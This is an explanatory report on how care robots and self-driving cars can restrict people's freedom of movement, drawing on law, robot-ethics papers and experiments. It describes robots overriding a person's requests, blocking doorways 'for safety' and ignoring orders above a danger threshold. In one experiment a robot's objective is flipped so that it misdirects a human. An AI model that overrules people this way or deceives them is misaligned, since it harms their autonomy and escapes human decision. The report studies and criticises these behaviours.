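# Robots and self-driving cars that restrict people's freedom of movement: how it could happen and what testing can prevent

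## What counts as a machine restricting a person's movement

A care robot is a robot that helps, watches over or moves a person who needs support. A robotaxi is a hired car that drives with no human driver aboard. Both control things that people need to get about, such as a doorway, a hoist beside the bed or a set of car doors. So either machine can stop someone from going where they want, whether or not anyone intended it.

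In one invented case, a woman in sheltered housing is about to leave her flat at half past eight in the evening to visit a neighbour when the robot that brings her pills rolls into the doorway. She asks it to move. A recorded voice replies that it is late and that the night staff have a message, and when she steps to the left, the robot rolls left. In another invented case, a man in a robotaxi changes his mind about a party and asks to get out at the next corner. The car drives past the corner and stops a few streets later behind a parked lorry, but the car's doors are locked. He presses the help button and waits for an answer.

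An onlooker couldn't tell what had gone wrong in either case, or whether anything had. The robot's maker may have written a rule about residents and evenings, and a latch in the car may have jammed. Telling such causes apart requires a rough understanding of how these machines use sensor data to choose and carry out an action.

### How the machine gets to an action

Cameras, microphones and, on many cars, laser scanners feed software that estimates what is nearby and where. Other software predicts what the people and vehicles around the machine will do next, and the result of each action the machine could take. The machine's objective is the condition its designers want its decisions to bring about, or the quantity they want them to maximise. The planner compares the possible actions by how well their predicted results meet that objective, and picks one. Motors, brakes and locks carry out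 the choice, and the cycle repeats, many times a second in a car.

Sensing and prediction can fail separately. *Right to Life, Liberty and Security of Persons* (Stahl, 2023) describes two crashes that illustrate this. In 2016, according to Tesla, the sensors of a car using its driver-assistance system, Autopilot, failed to distinguish a white lorry from a bright sky. After an Uber test car crashed in 2018, US investigators found that its software could not correctly classify a pedestrian crossing mid-block or predict her path.

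The planner's part is easiest to see as arithmetic. A simple planner works out an expected cost C for each possible action a:

C(a) = Σ p(o | a) × c(o)

Here o is an outcome, p(o | a) is the predicted probability of that outcome if the machine does a, and c(o) is how bad the designers rated it. For each action, the planner adds up p(o | a) × c(o) over all the outcomes, then picks the action with the lowest total.

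Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the makers of the pill robot rate the harm of a fall at 100 and the harm of standing in a resident's way at 1. The robot's software predicts a 4% chance of a fall if the robot steps aside and 0.5% if it stays in the doorway. The expected harm is then 4 for stepping aside and 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 for blocking, so the robot blocks. If the makers had rated standing in her way at 5, the expected harm of blocking would have been 5.5 and the robot would have moved. If they had kept that rating at 1 but let the robot walk along with her, with a 1% chance of a fall and 0.2 for the intrusion, the expected harm would have been 1.2, lower than for either original option. And if the 4% is wrong, and a steady walker like her has a 0.8% chance of falling, stepping aside was the better of the original two. Whether the robot blocks the woman therefore depends on a prediction,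 a weight and a list of options, none of which she can see.

Designers can also add a constraint, a rule that forbids an action however well it scores, such as "Never stand in a doorway that a person is walking towards."

Many care robots have no way to block anyone's movement. *Human Autonomy as a Design Principle for Socially Assistive Robots* (Wilson, 2022) describes Assist, a design for a robot that coaches people through everyday tasks. It can nag them, but only with words and gestures. Its software uses the person's speech and gaze to sort their need for help into five levels, starting with a state of flow that the robot should not interrupt. The Hint Engine then plans the remaining steps of the task, with the person's preferences as constraints, and builds a hint around the next step. Hints come in four strengths, from supportive words up to gestures.

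Some newer robots use a language-model planner, in which a large language model turns instructions and observations into robot actions. Such a robot may have no cost table to read. It still chooses among actions, but its training and instructions determine which ones it favors, so the kind of sum above is harder to check.

The last part of the system is the remote staff who can talk to robotaxi passengers and help a car that is stuck. How much they can do varies, and *Robot Autonomy vs. Human Autonomy* (Formosa, 2021) gives the usual terms for this. With a human in the loop, the robot waits until a person tells it which option to take. With a human on the loop, a person may choose, but the robot goes ahead if nobody does. With a human out of the loop, nobody can choose. If the man in the robotaxi has to wait in a queue for the help line, a car with a human on the loop is controlled only by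 its planner until someone answers.

By late 2026, robotaxis are an ordinary paid service in a number of American and Chinese cities, and operators include Waymo and Baidu's Apollo Go. Care robots are far less established. Most of those in use talk to people, give reminders, carry things or help staff with lifting, and few handle a frail person's body without a carer operating them.

### The definition, and five forms

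In this report, a machine restricts a person's movement if anything it does, or fails to do, stops them going where they want, makes them go elsewhere, or keeps them where they are. This definition depends only on the effect, so a restriction can be unintended or justified. A robot that stops a confused man from walking into traffic restricts his movement, and a robot that blocks a narrow corridor because its battery has died restricts the movement of anyone trying to get past. Whether a restriction is justified is a question to ask after establishing that it exists.

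A machine can restrict a person's movement in five ways. It can block them by putting its body, or a barrier it controls, between them and where they are going. It can confine them to a space, for example by locking a car door or gripping their arm. It can carry them off to somewhere they didn't choose, as when a car drives past the requested stop or a powered wheelchair turns back towards the ward. It can take away their means of moving, as when a robot puts a walking frame in a cupboard and the person can't get to the door even though the way is clear. It can also refuse to serve them, which looks the mildest, as when a hoist doesn't lift or a hired car won't accept a destination.

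A machine's refusal to serve should count as restricting a person's movement only when the person depends on the machine. Otherwise, every late taxi would count. If a man cannot get out of bed without a hoist, a hoist that will not lift keeps him there just as a strap would, but it is only an inconvenience if he can call a carer who comes in two minutes. The same limit applies to the other forms of restriction. A person is merely inconvenienced when they can still get where they were going, by means really open to them, with modest time and effort. For example, a robot that moves aside when asked, or a parked car that someone has to walk around, delays them by a few seconds. There is no sharp line, because what is modest for a commuter may be too much for someone who can walk thirty metres on a good day.

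Persuasion does not restrict movement, because a person can still leave when a robot reminds or advises them, even repeatedly. People seem to draw the line in about the same place. HRI Value Compass' *Agency*, a guide to values in the design of robots that work with people, reports that participants in studies of rules for healthcare robots accepted repeated prompts to take medication but rejected physical restraint outright, even as a way of helping. The guide also records worries about robots becoming "bossy", so acceptance of prompts has its limits.

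Threats and lies are harder to classify because they don't physically block anyone. If the robot tells the woman that the lift is broken when it is working, and she stays in as a result, that counts as restriction. The lie differs from persuasion because it makes her believe she can't leave, rather than giving her reasons to stay and letting her choose.

Autonomy has two meanings that are easy to confuse. Formosa, drawing on earlier work, defines machine autonomy as a computer's ability to follow a complex algorithm in response to its surroundings without real-time human input. Wilson defines human autonomy as the ability to act independently and freely make decisions about oneself, including decisions that fit one's values and don't result from coercion or outside pressure. Formosa adds that philosophers usually require competence, such as the ability to reflect on one's values, and authenticity,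 meaning that the values really are one's own. A person also needs enough worthwhile options. In an example Formosa borrows from the philosopher Joseph Raz, a man stuck in a pit makes choices all day but has hardly any autonomy, because he can choose only whether to eat, sleep or scratch his ear, now or a little later.

Freedom of movement is only one part of autonomy, but it is a big part because someone who can't leave a room loses most of the options outside it. Paternalism means overruling a person for their own good, and Formosa gives the standard objection that it bypasses their consent. A robot that blocks a doorway may be paternalistic, but a machine can also restrict movement without paternalism, as when a jammed car door traps someone inside.

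### What the law already asks of human carers

For decades, courts and regulators have used tests designed for people to distinguish restrictions on movement from ordinary care. Three of these tests are relevant to machines, but they differ considerably in whether they require human intent.

The British test concerns "deprivation of liberty", a term from article 5 of the European Convention on Human Rights. It matters most for people who lack mental capacity, which is the ability to make a particular decision for oneself. According to the UK Supreme Court's *A Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland* (2026), a person lacks capacity if an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain makes them unable to understand, retain, use and weigh the relevant information or to communicate a decision. Capacity is specific to each decision, so the woman in the doorway might be unable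 to choose between care homes but able to decide to see her neighbour.

From 2014, British courts used the "acid test" from the Cheshire West case. A person who lacked capacity to decide on their living arrangements was deprived of liberty if they were under continuous supervision and control and "not free to leave". The carers' reasons didn't matter, nor did whether the person was content. A resident who lacked this capacity would easily have met the test if a robot watched them all day and stopped them from leaving.

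On 2 June 2026 the Supreme Court unanimously overruled Cheshire West. Courts must now assess the person's concrete situation, including the type, duration, effects and manner of the measures. Their purpose and whether the person objects are also relevant, but no single factor is decisive. In borderline cases, courts can compare the situation with a prison cell. Someone without legal capacity can still give "valid consent" to confinement if they are aware enough of their living arrangements to show whether they are happy with them, but judges should not infer consent where there is serious doubt. The ruling had no grace period (Mental Capacity Law and Policy, *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West*).

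So "not free to leave" is still a factor, but only one among many. *Experiencing the 'necessary element' of coercion* (Mental Capacity Law and Policy, 2026) quotes the judge in the autumn case of TW, who warned against overstating the change because the Supreme Court had not called the two old factors irrelevant. He saw a spectrum forming across the decided cases, some of which were older than the ruling. At one end were young people happy in a foster placement or a special school, and at the other was a teenager who strongly objected to a secure unit.

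Cases in the middle of that spectrum have gone different ways. A young woman known as P lived behind locked external doors and could not go out without support. The judge found that this was "clearly" a deprivation of liberty, with reasoning that Weightmans' *Picking Up The Pieces* (2026) describes as much like the old test. A man known as AR was under continuous supervision, and staff could physically redirect him when they thought it necessary, but he was found not to be deprived of his liberty. According to Solicitors Journal's *Re AR*, the judge saw the restrictions as protective rather than punitive. The Justice Gap's *Supreme Court ruling ‘sets us back decades and removes safeguards’* reports that three charities, Mencap, Mind and the National Autistic Society, have called the Supreme Court's ruling "the biggest rollback of disability rights in a generation". They worry that people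 whose arrangements no longer count as a deprivation will also lose the independent reviews that came with that status. The Care Quality Commission's *CQC statement on the Supreme Court's judgment on deprivation of liberty* reminds English care providers that they must still act in a person's best interests, and that "valid consent" to confinement is not consent to care or treatment.

The acid test does not require a human to have intended the confinement. Under the new test, a court may consider the measure's purpose, but can find a deprivation whatever that purpose was. The Department of Health and Social Care (2026), in *UK Supreme Court 2026 judgment on what constitutes a deprivation of liberty*, adds that someone or something must impose the restriction on the person against their will, so being held back by one's own illness is unlikely to count. These cases concern staff, locks and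 sensors, and the tests were not written for a robot's planning software. If a robot kept a resident in her flat for a week because of a bad map, my guess is that a judge would probably consider why the care provider put the robot there and how long the confinement lasted.

Article 5 also has a high threshold. It covers deprivation of liberty but not mere restriction of movement, and the Supreme Court describes the difference as one of degree or intensity. The European court also requires the state to bear some responsibility. Being locked in a robotaxi for ten minutes would almost certainly not qualify.

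American nursing-home rules cover much smaller movements. The *State Operations Manual* of the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that sets standards for these homes, defines freedom of movement as any change in place or position of the body, or any part of it, that the person is physically able to control. It counts any manual method, device, equipment or material as a physical restraint if it is on or next to the resident's body, the resident cannot easily remove it, and it restricts their freedom of movement or normal access to their own body.

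That definition depends on a restraint's effect, and purpose matters only in the prohibition. The federal rule, reproduced in eCFR's *Freedom from abuse, neglect, and exploitation*, gives residents the right to be free from restraints that staff impose for discipline or convenience and that the residents' medical symptoms don't require. It also bans involuntary seclusion, which would more naturally cover a robot that shut a resident in her room. Separating effect from purpose suits machines rather well, because an inspector can establish that a robot's arm was holding someone down without first settling what purpose, if any, the robot was serving at that moment.

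False imprisonment, the oldest of the three, is a wrong for which the victim can sue anyone, including private companies. The confinement must be complete, but it can last any length of time. In the English case Bird v Jones (1845), a bridge company had fenced off part of its bridge for people watching a regatta. A man who could not get through lost his claim because he could have turned round and gone back.

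Intention matters for false imprisonment. The American Law Institute's Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of US law that courts often follow, requires that a person act intending to confine someone. English courts also accept recklessness, but treat carelessness as a matter for the law of negligence. The person need only intend the confinement, and honestly believing they have the right to impose it is no defence. A prison governor who held a woman 59 days too long had to pay her damages, even though her sentence had been calculated by the method accepted at the time. So a company that programs its cars to keep the doors locked until a fare clears intends to confine the passenger. If a door latch fails, the company has no such intention, and the passenger would have to argue negligence or a defective product. A third case falls between these two, in which the car's planning software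 keeps the doors shut for reasons that nobody at the company foresaw. False imprisonment fits this case badly because no human made the decision to confine the passenger.

The tests also treat some forms of restriction differently from others. All three were developed for people who were locked in, strapped down or held. A robot that puts someone's walking frame in a cupboard attaches nothing to the person, so the CMS definition seems not to cover it, although a British court could consider it along with the other circumstances. A refusal to serve is even less likely to count. In Herd v Weardale Steel (1915), the House of Lords rejected the claim of a miner whose employer refused his request to be brought up in the cage before his shift ended. Because he had gone down on agreed terms, failing to provide a way out was not imprisonment. A robotaxi company would probably cite this case to defend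 a refusal to serve.

### Hard cases

A bed-exit alarm sounds when a resident starts to get up, but it doesn't physically hold anyone. CMS still lists "position change alarms" in its guidance on restraint, and its *Physical Restraints Critical Element Pathway* (2023), the form that inspectors use, includes seeing such an alarm among the reasons to start a restraint check. Presumably this is because residents learn to lie still if getting up brings a loud noise and then someone who puts them back to bed. Direct Supply, a vendor and so a weak authority, interprets the CMS guidance to mean that a device could be a restraint even if it restricts a resident only psychologically. Under the definition used here, an alarm is part of a restriction if it brings a carer or a robot to return the resident to bed, or if she dreads it enough to stay put. It is not a restriction if it brings a carer to walk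 with her.

A robot standing in front of the stairs counts as blocking if there is no other practical way down and it does not move when asked, whether it is guarding the stairs or merely parked there. Legal rules treat this robot differently. If it stands a few feet from the resident, it is hardly "adjacent" to her body in the CMS sense. The federal rule for veterans' homes, in the copy published by FindLaw, does not require adjacency and covers any method of physically restricting a person's freedom of movement, so it would apply to the same robot. There is no false imprisonment while she can move freely around the upper floor and has another way out.

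A child lock restricts movement by confinement, although the machine decides nothing. An adult sets a latch, and the child can't open the door. Hardly anybody minds this restriction, and the lock alone carries little legal weight. In the case of PK and MK, 18-year-old twins with significant disabilities, Mills & Reeve's *Post-AGNI Decision* (2026) lists child locks during transport along with movement sensors, window restrictors and locked external doors. The court found that these measures together did not deprive the twins of their liberty. The case changes with who is locked in and who can release the lock. An adult passenger who asks to get out of a car that only software can open has lost the freedom to leave when they choose, which the child never had.

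If a passenger tells a self-driving car to stop on a motorway and it carries on to the next exit, the car restricts his movement, because it keeps him inside and takes him further than he wished. This is also an override, meaning that the machine acts against what a person has asked for. A human taxi driver would do the same and would be right to, but the definition of a restriction should not depend on blame. A definition that excused this car would have to include a theory of when stopping is safe, and then nobody could use it to ask whether the car was right to keep going. The car has only delayed the passenger if it lets him out after leaving the motorway, but if it drives on to the original destination, it has taken him there against his wishes.

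### By design, and by three other routes

Watching a robot block a doorway doesn't show whether its makers designed it to do so, and neither does knowing that it calculated the risk of falls. The makers designed the restriction if they included blocking among the robot's options for use on unsteady residents. They did not design it if they gave the robot only a map, wheels and a heavy penalty for falls, and it started blocking the doorway on its own.

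A restriction is by design when the machine restricts people in a situation where its makers or operators decided it should. In a malfunction, a part or program fails to do what its designers specified, as when a wheel motor fails and leaves the robot blocking a doorway. In faulty reasoning, every part works as built, but the machine misjudges the situation or weighs it wrongly, as when it mistakes a steady walker for someone about to fall. A restriction is an instrumental step when the planner chooses it because it helps with some other goal, and the planner's predictions may be accurate. For example, a robot might keep residents at home so that it can finish the pill round on time.

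## Care robots that block or restrain people for their safety

Designers who deliberately give a care robot the power to restrict someone's movement usually do so for safety. For example, a robot could stand in front of a resident who is heading for the basement stairs, and many families would probably want it to. In *The Rights and Wrongs of Robot Care*, Noel and Amanda Sharkey argue that it is hard to object to a robot using this power in an emergency, but that the power is difficult to limit afterwards.

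### The Sharkeys' argument

The argument starts from a carer's duty to keep people safe from physical harm, which doesn't justify every means of doing so. A straitjacket and a padded room would keep almost anyone safe, but they would usually violate the person's rights to liberty and to protection from psychological cruelty. A carer therefore has to weigh safety against other rights, and the right balance depends on the person. The Sharkeys imagine someone opening a drawer full of sharp kitchen knives. A carer should not leap on an ordinary elderly person who does this, but may have a duty to restrain someone with severe suicidal tendencies. If the person has dementia but still manages at home, even a warning may be inappropriate. With a young child, the carer should put the knives out of reach.

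In an emergency, a robot might be able to stop a woman who is about to walk into heavy traffic. If a person were steering the robot by remote control, it would be irresponsible not to use it to stop her. The Sharkeys ask whether the answer should change when the robot acts on its own. If the robot can predict the danger, stopping her seems legitimate. It then also seems legitimate for the robot to take matches out of someone's hands, get between them and a hot stove, or gently hold them back.

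The robot has to judge what counts as dangerous. Traffic is an easy case, but a robot that acts on predicted harm might also take doughnuts from a child to prevent obesity, or a bottle from an older woman in case she gets drunk and falls. The Sharkeys call this a "slippery slope toward authoritarian robotics". They don't trust robots to judge danger, because programmers can write rules only for the dangers they anticipate and robots are bad at working out what people intend. A human carer who sees a child piling up blocks can guess that he is trying to reach the window handle.

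That last claim is dated, because the Sharkeys were writing in the early 2010s about robots that followed hand-written rules. A language-model planner doesn't need a rule about blocks and windows, and a current model could probably guess from a picture what the child was doing. But a better guess doesn't settle whether the robot should step in. Even if it correctly predicts that the woman will finish the bottle, it still needs some reason to leave her alone.

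### How slippery the slope is

A slippery slope argument can be a claim about logic, that anyone who accepts the first case has no principled reason to reject the last. It can also be a claim about practice, that people who accept the first case will go on to accept the last, even though they had good reasons to stop.

As a claim about logic, this one looks weak. The woman in the road may die within seconds, while the drinker may never fall. Holding the woman back takes a moment, but keeping the drinker from alcohol means taking the bottle away every evening. The woman in the road almost certainly doesn't want to be hit, whereas the drinker wants her drink. John Stuart Mill relied on this last difference in *On Liberty* (1859). If a man is about to cross a bridge known to be unsafe and there is no time to warn him, Mill would allow a bystander to seize him, because he doesn't want to fall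 into the river. If the bridge is only risky, Mill would warn him and let him choose.

A planner that only adds up expected harms can't make Mill's distinction. Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that the designers rate being hit by a lorry at 1,000, a fall at 100 and the intrusion of being stopped at 1, and that stopping the person removes the risk. If the woman in the road has a 30% chance of being hit, the expected harm of leaving her alone is 300, so the robot grabs her. If the wine brings a 2% chance of a fall, the expected harm is 2, which is still more than 1, so the robot takes the bottle. For the planner, the two cases differ only in the size of the expected harm. If the designers rated the intrusion at 5, the robot would leave the bottle alone at a 2% chance of a fall but take it at 6%.

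A constraint that forbids the robot to hold anyone unless death or serious injury is seconds away, and a warning has failed or would come too late, would work better. The designers could also forbid the robot ever to take away food or drink. Whether small restrictions lead to larger ones therefore depends partly on how the designers build the planner.

The claim that robots will restrict more and more areas in practice is harder to dismiss. The Sharkeys expect commercial pressure for robots that can supervise people while their carers are away for longer, and they say a maker could easily add a map of danger areas to such a robot. Each area added to the map reduces a risk that the care provider could be blamed for, but it also limits where the resident can go. A care home is more likely to face a complaint when a resident breaks a hip than when a resident is bored, so it will probably add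 areas more often than it removes them. The Sharkeys give no real case of this happening, so it is a prediction based on incentives.

### Confinement without due process

The Sharkeys also worry about such restrictions accumulating. They write that a robot that keeps an older person away from certain places could "be equivalent to imprisonment in the home without trial". Their paper *Granny and the robots* (2010) applies the same idea to a smart home that locks the door when its sensors detect the resident trying to leave. They also consider a robot that follows someone outside and guides them home.

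The word "trial" matters as much as "imprisonment" because there are already legal procedures for deciding when carers may restrict people's liberty to protect them. The Sharkeys fear that technology will erode liberty covertly by bypassing those procedures. If a nurse locks a resident in, the resident's family can ask the nurse why, and a form may record who made the decision. If a robot blocks the same door because of a default setting, perhaps nobody has made a decision about that resident. The robot might also block the door for only a minute at a time, so no single block looks like confinement, even if a month of them amounts to it.

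Due process makes more sense for the standing rule that lets a robot block someone than for each time it does so, because there is no time for a hearing when a resident is about to step into the road. Human carers also have to act first and explain afterwards. Before a robot could block a particular resident, someone with the authority would have to approve what it may block and for how long. The robot would record each occasion, and the resident or her family could challenge the permission. None of this would delay the robot in an emergency.

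The Sharkeys describe one system favorably, a smart home that Orpwood and colleagues developed for a man with dementia. The developers recorded his habits in detail and consulted his daughter and care workers. If he left the cooker or a tap on for some time, the system turned it off, but he could override it. When he got out of bed at night, the toilet light came on and a voice suggested he go there. If he went near the front door at night, he heard a recording of his daughter encouraging him to go back to bed. If he left anyway, the system alerted staff in the building. His sleep and urinary continence improved.

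A single case in one man's flat, with no robot involved, is weak evidence, but it shows that a system can respond to a dangerous habit without locking anything. The recording of his daughter's voice is more questionable, because a man with dementia might believe she was really in the hall. Playing it would then be closer to deception than advice.

### Autonomy now or autonomy later

Tom Sorell and Heather Draper wrote an ethical framework for ACCOMPANY, a European project that adapted a robot called Care-O-bot as a home companion for older people. The framework covers people who have mental capacity. It lists six values, including safety, privacy and social contact, and normally gives priority to autonomy, the person's freedom to make their own choices.

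Sorell and Draper reason that an older person with mental capacity is an adult like any other. People let a middle-aged man take up skiing even though he may hurt himself. If an older woman would rather be bruised for a week than stay in her chair or use a walking frame, Sorell and Draper think a robot should let her get up, and that she should be able to switch off its reminders about the frame. They put safety before autonomy when her life or physical well-being is seriously at risk. They accept that a fall that is minor at 45 may not be minor at 90, but they want a high threshold for what counts as serious harm, because a cautious safety policy could otherwise leave an older person with almost no choices.

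The hardest case for this view comes from the Sharkeys, who ask what a lifting robot should do if someone tells it to drop them off a balcony. Sorell and Draper would have it refuse, since a robot can't normally tell whether someone is competent to make such a request. That is surely right, and refusing to drop someone doesn't restrain them. But then the robot probably can't tell whether someone is competent to decide to go out at night either. A rule that puts autonomy first for people with capacity therefore needs a human to tell the robot who has it. One setting per resident wouldn't be enough, because a person can have capacity for one decision but not another.

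Jenkins and Draper (2015), in *Care, Monitoring, and Companionship*, argue that carers can limit an older person's autonomy in the short term to protect it in the longer term. A woman who breaks her hip on the way to her neighbour's flat may never make that visit again, so a robot that keeps her in on an icy evening might leave her freer over the whole winter. This is a better argument than saying that safety matters more, because it appeals to autonomy, the value that paternalism usually overrides. Draper also helped write the autonomy-first framework, and she and Jenkins regard their conclusions as generally compatible with it.

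But most harm to someone's health also reduces their later autonomy. Doughnuts can contribute to diabetes, and wine can lead to a fall. Without a limit, the argument would permit every restriction at the bottom of the Sharkeys' slippery slope. Restricting someone now also means a certain loss of freedom for a predicted gain. A 92-year-old woman who spends her good months indoors to protect later ones may die before she benefits.

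Jenkins and Draper do propose one check, that everyone should negotiate and agree on the terms of the robot's use in advance. If the woman agreed in October that the robot could stop her on icy steps, then by stopping her in January it would be enforcing her own earlier choice. But she may have changed her mind by then, and whether a robot should defer to the earlier or the later choice is a separate question.

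They also think that carers' interests count in their own right. If a relative may inherit an older man's gambling debts, they argue, the relative's interest can outweigh his comparatively trivial interest in playing. Restricting him for that reason is no longer paternalism, because the benefit goes to someone else. Applied to movement, this argument would give a tired daughter some say over whether her father risks another fall that she will have to deal with. Her interest is real, but once a robot may restrict him for her sake, it becomes much harder to set limits on what the robot may do.

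### What older people and carers accept

Jenkins and Draper's conclusions draw on 21 focus groups with 123 people in the UK, France and the Netherlands. Some groups were made up of people aged 62 to 95, some of paid carers, and others of friends or relatives who cared for an older person unpaid. The researchers gave every group the same four fictional stories they had written to bring out conflicts between values such as safety and independence.

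In one story, Marie, aged 78, likes her robot's reminders about antibiotics but resists its efforts to get her moving so that her ulcers heal. In another, Nina, aged 70, is rude to her daughter and carers, and the robot refuses to cooperate when she is rude. The story closest to restricting movement is about Louis, who is 75 and often falls. He plays online poker through his robot and won't let it tell his family when he falls. His daughters-in-law have taken away his walking sticks to make him use a frame. His family also want to reprogram the robot to report his falls and stop him playing poker.

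Participants mostly thought the family should have consulted professionals before deciding about the sticks. Some older people and unpaid carers said the money Louis played poker with was his own. Paid carers usually agreed, as long as he had mental capacity. Some paid carers suspected the family of protecting their inheritance, but some older people thought the family had a fair point, since the children would have to deal with the consequences.

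Participants were more sympathetic to the robot reporting Louis's falls. Some in all three kinds of group thought that the people who looked after him had a legitimate interest in knowing about them. The older people were the most willing to let a robot monitor someone's health and pass the information on, which surprised the researchers, although a few called it "unethical" or "Big Brother-ish". Jenkins and Draper suggest that participants saw the robot as a source of information for human carers, who would then decide what to do.

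These findings have limitations. Most participants came from the project's own user panels, and some had already taken part in earlier sessions. The paper reports quotations and themes but not how many people held each view. More importantly, none of the four stories has a robot physically stopping anyone. The studies of healthcare-robot rules mentioned earlier, in which people accepted repeated prompts but rejected restraint outright, come closer to that case. Together, the results suggest that people will tolerate a robot that nags or reports but want a human to make any decision to restrict someone.

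The stories also show how a robot's list of dangers could grow. Louis's family start with his falls and then turn to his poker playing, and Nina's robot polices her manners. The researchers invented these requests to provoke discussion, but many participants could see both sides of them. If real families make similar requests, some of what they ask to add to the list will have little to do with anyone's safety.

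### A robot that steps in the way

The Sharkeys' traffic case requires a robot that can predict where someone is heading and get there first. Alan Winfield, a roboticist at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory, and two colleagues built a small one. *Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) begins with a thought experiment in which a robot and a human are both heading for a hole in the ground. For each of the robot's four possible next actions, its software simulates what would happen to both and scores the danger from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal).

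| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to human | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | Robot is safe, human falls in |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | Robot and human collide at low speed |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Robot is safe, human falls in |

If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot then chooses an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise, it chooses the action least dangerous to the human. Here the human's danger scores are 10, 10, 4 and 10, so the robot goes ahead right. It does this even though it causes a collision and puts itself in some danger, because every other action leaves the human in the hole.

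The table has no column for what the human wants, but it hardly needs one in this case, because someone walking towards a hole without noticing it doesn't want to fall in. The table also has no row for shouting a warning. If the robot could shout, and its software predicted that the human would listen, both danger scores would be 0 and the robot wouldn't have to collide with the human.

For the real test, the team used e-pucks, small wheeled robots, in an arena measuring 2.2 by 1.8 metres. The hole was a virtual square with sides of 60 centimetres. Robot A had the prediction software, and robot H played the human. H drove straight towards the hole, which it could not detect, and steered around any obstacle in its path.

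Every half second, A's software took both robots' positions from an overhead tracking system and simulated about 30 possible moves, looking 10 seconds ahead. The simulator ran on a laptop because it needed more computing power than the robot's small computer had. With so many moves to score, the team replaced the hand-written numbers with a formula. The formula favoured moves towards A's destination, but if H was in danger, it gave more weight to moves towards H.

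Robot A diverted robot H from the hole in every run. Winfield (2025) explains in *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't* that H detected A in its path and turned away, so the "collision" was obstacle avoidance rather than a crash.

The team then added a second "human", H2, which started at the same distance from the hole as H. They deliberately gave A no rule for choosing between the two, partly because they thought ethicists should write such a rule. *On internal models part 2 ethical robot* (Winfield, 2014) reports 33 runs. A saved one of the two in 16 runs, both in 3 and neither in 14. So it saved at least one in about 58% of runs, even though there was clearly time to save one.

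Winfield found the reason when the team studied the videos. A would start towards one robot, detect that the other was also in danger, and turn. Because the software made a fresh choice every half second and kept no record of the last one, A could go back and forth until it was too late to help either. Winfield, Blum and Liu (2015), in *Ethics for Autonomous Robots*, say that making the robot stick to its first decision would be "just as bad", presumably because it would then ignore the second person even if it could no longer help the first. A care robot would face the same problem if two unsteady residents stood up at once.

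The experiment shows that a simple robot can intercept someone in real time, but it doesn't test the hardest part of the Sharkeys' argument. The programmers gave A the hole's location, so it never had to judge what was dangerous. H also turned away whenever A got close. A resident determined to get past might instead try to squeeze around the robot, which could cause the fall it was meant to prevent.

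Vanderelst and Winfield (2017), in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, went on to test what such a robot does when it also has an order from the human. They used two NAO robots, which are small humanoids, and again one of them played the human. For each possible action, the helper's software predicted how far from the danger the human would end up. It turned that distance, d, into a safety score:

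I = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

With d in metres, the score is about 0.08 at the dangerous spot and 0.92 half a metre away. If an action scores above 0.75, the software rates it by the helper's own safety and by whether it follows the human's order. If the score is 0.75 or lower, only the human's safety counts. The formula gives 0.75 at a distance of about 36 centimetres, so the software ignores the order if it predicts that the human will end up closer to the danger than that.

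In the fourth experiment, the "human" told the helper to go to one side of the arena and then walked towards the danger on the other. The helper blocked the way until the "human" stopped, and only then carried out the order.

Vanderelst and Winfield chose the numbers in the formula arbitrarily and say that other values give similar results. That's fine for a demonstration, but in a care home the threshold would determine when the robot stopped obeying a resident, so somebody would have to justify it. The experiment also tested only an order about where the helper should go. The woman in the doorway is ordering the robot to let her past, and a robot built this way would ignore that too if its software calculated that she was too close to danger.

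### One changed line of code

A robot that can predict where someone is going can use the prediction for other purposes. Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, showed this with a guessing game between two NAO robots, a helper and a "human". The arena had two buttons, and only the helper knew which was correct. The "human" walked towards one of them. About once a second, the helper's software predicted where the "human" was heading and compared five actions: doing nothing, going to either button, and pointing to either button.

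The software gave each predicted outcome one score for the human and another for the helper. In the first version, the helper chose the action with the best score for the human. If the "human" was heading for the wrong button, the helper waved its arms to point out the right one. Otherwise, it did not interfere.

The researchers then changed the single line that decides which score counts. When the line used the helper's own score, the helper went to the correct button itself, whatever the "human" was doing. When it used the negative of the "human's" score, the helper became what they call aggressive. It pointed to the wrong button if the "human" was heading for the correct one, and did nothing if the "human" was already heading for the wrong one.

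This is partly unsurprising, since any program that maximises a number will do the opposite if someone adds a minus sign. The demonstration was also very simple, and the helper's software assumed that the "human" would always go where it pointed. But all three versions used the same sensors, predictions and list of actions. A robot that can keep a resident away from the stairs can also keep her away from the front door. This could happen without malice, for example if a care home short of night staff just wanted fewer residents in the corridors.

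Vanderelst and Winfield considered making each robot check its ethical rules with a secure server and shut down if the check failed. They doubted that this would stop a determined designer or hacker, and concluded that engineering can't prevent misuse, so regulation backed by legislation is needed. A server check also wouldn't help if a care home's approved rules were too restrictive.

Winfield once thought that the benefits of ethical robots outweighed the risks, but he has become more doubtful. In *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all*, he explains that the danger of unscrupulous people compromising a robot's ethics gave him "very serious doubts" about building ethical decisions into safety-critical robots, such as driverless cars. In 2025 he wrote that there were still no ethical robots in real-world use and probably wouldn't be for some years.

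## Cars built to overrule their drivers and passengers

A car can overrule the person inside it without the kind of ethical software Winfield built. For example, a breath sensor that controls the ignition can stop a drunk driver from leaving a car park. A robotaxi passenger gives up far more control, because someone or something else makes nearly every decision a driver would make on a trip.

### Who decides in a robotaxi

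| Choice | Who holds it | What the passenger keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the trip happens | The operating company, which sets the service area and can close accounts, and the state, which issues permits | A request |
| Route | Software, on roads the company has approved | The destination |
| Speed | Software, within legal limits | Nothing |
| Stopping place | Software, sometimes with advice from remote staff | A request |
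| Moment of getting out | Software while the car is moving, then the passenger | The door handle, once the car has stopped and unlocked |

Fossa (2024) points out in *Artificial intelligence and human autonomy* that a driver can ignore a satnav, whereas an automated car carries out the route its software picks. The software scores routes on criteria its programmers chose, such as travel time. A passenger may care more about avoiding a street where she feels unsafe, or one where cameras would record her. The company may also favour certain routes for its own reasons, for example if shops pay it to drive potential customers past their windows.

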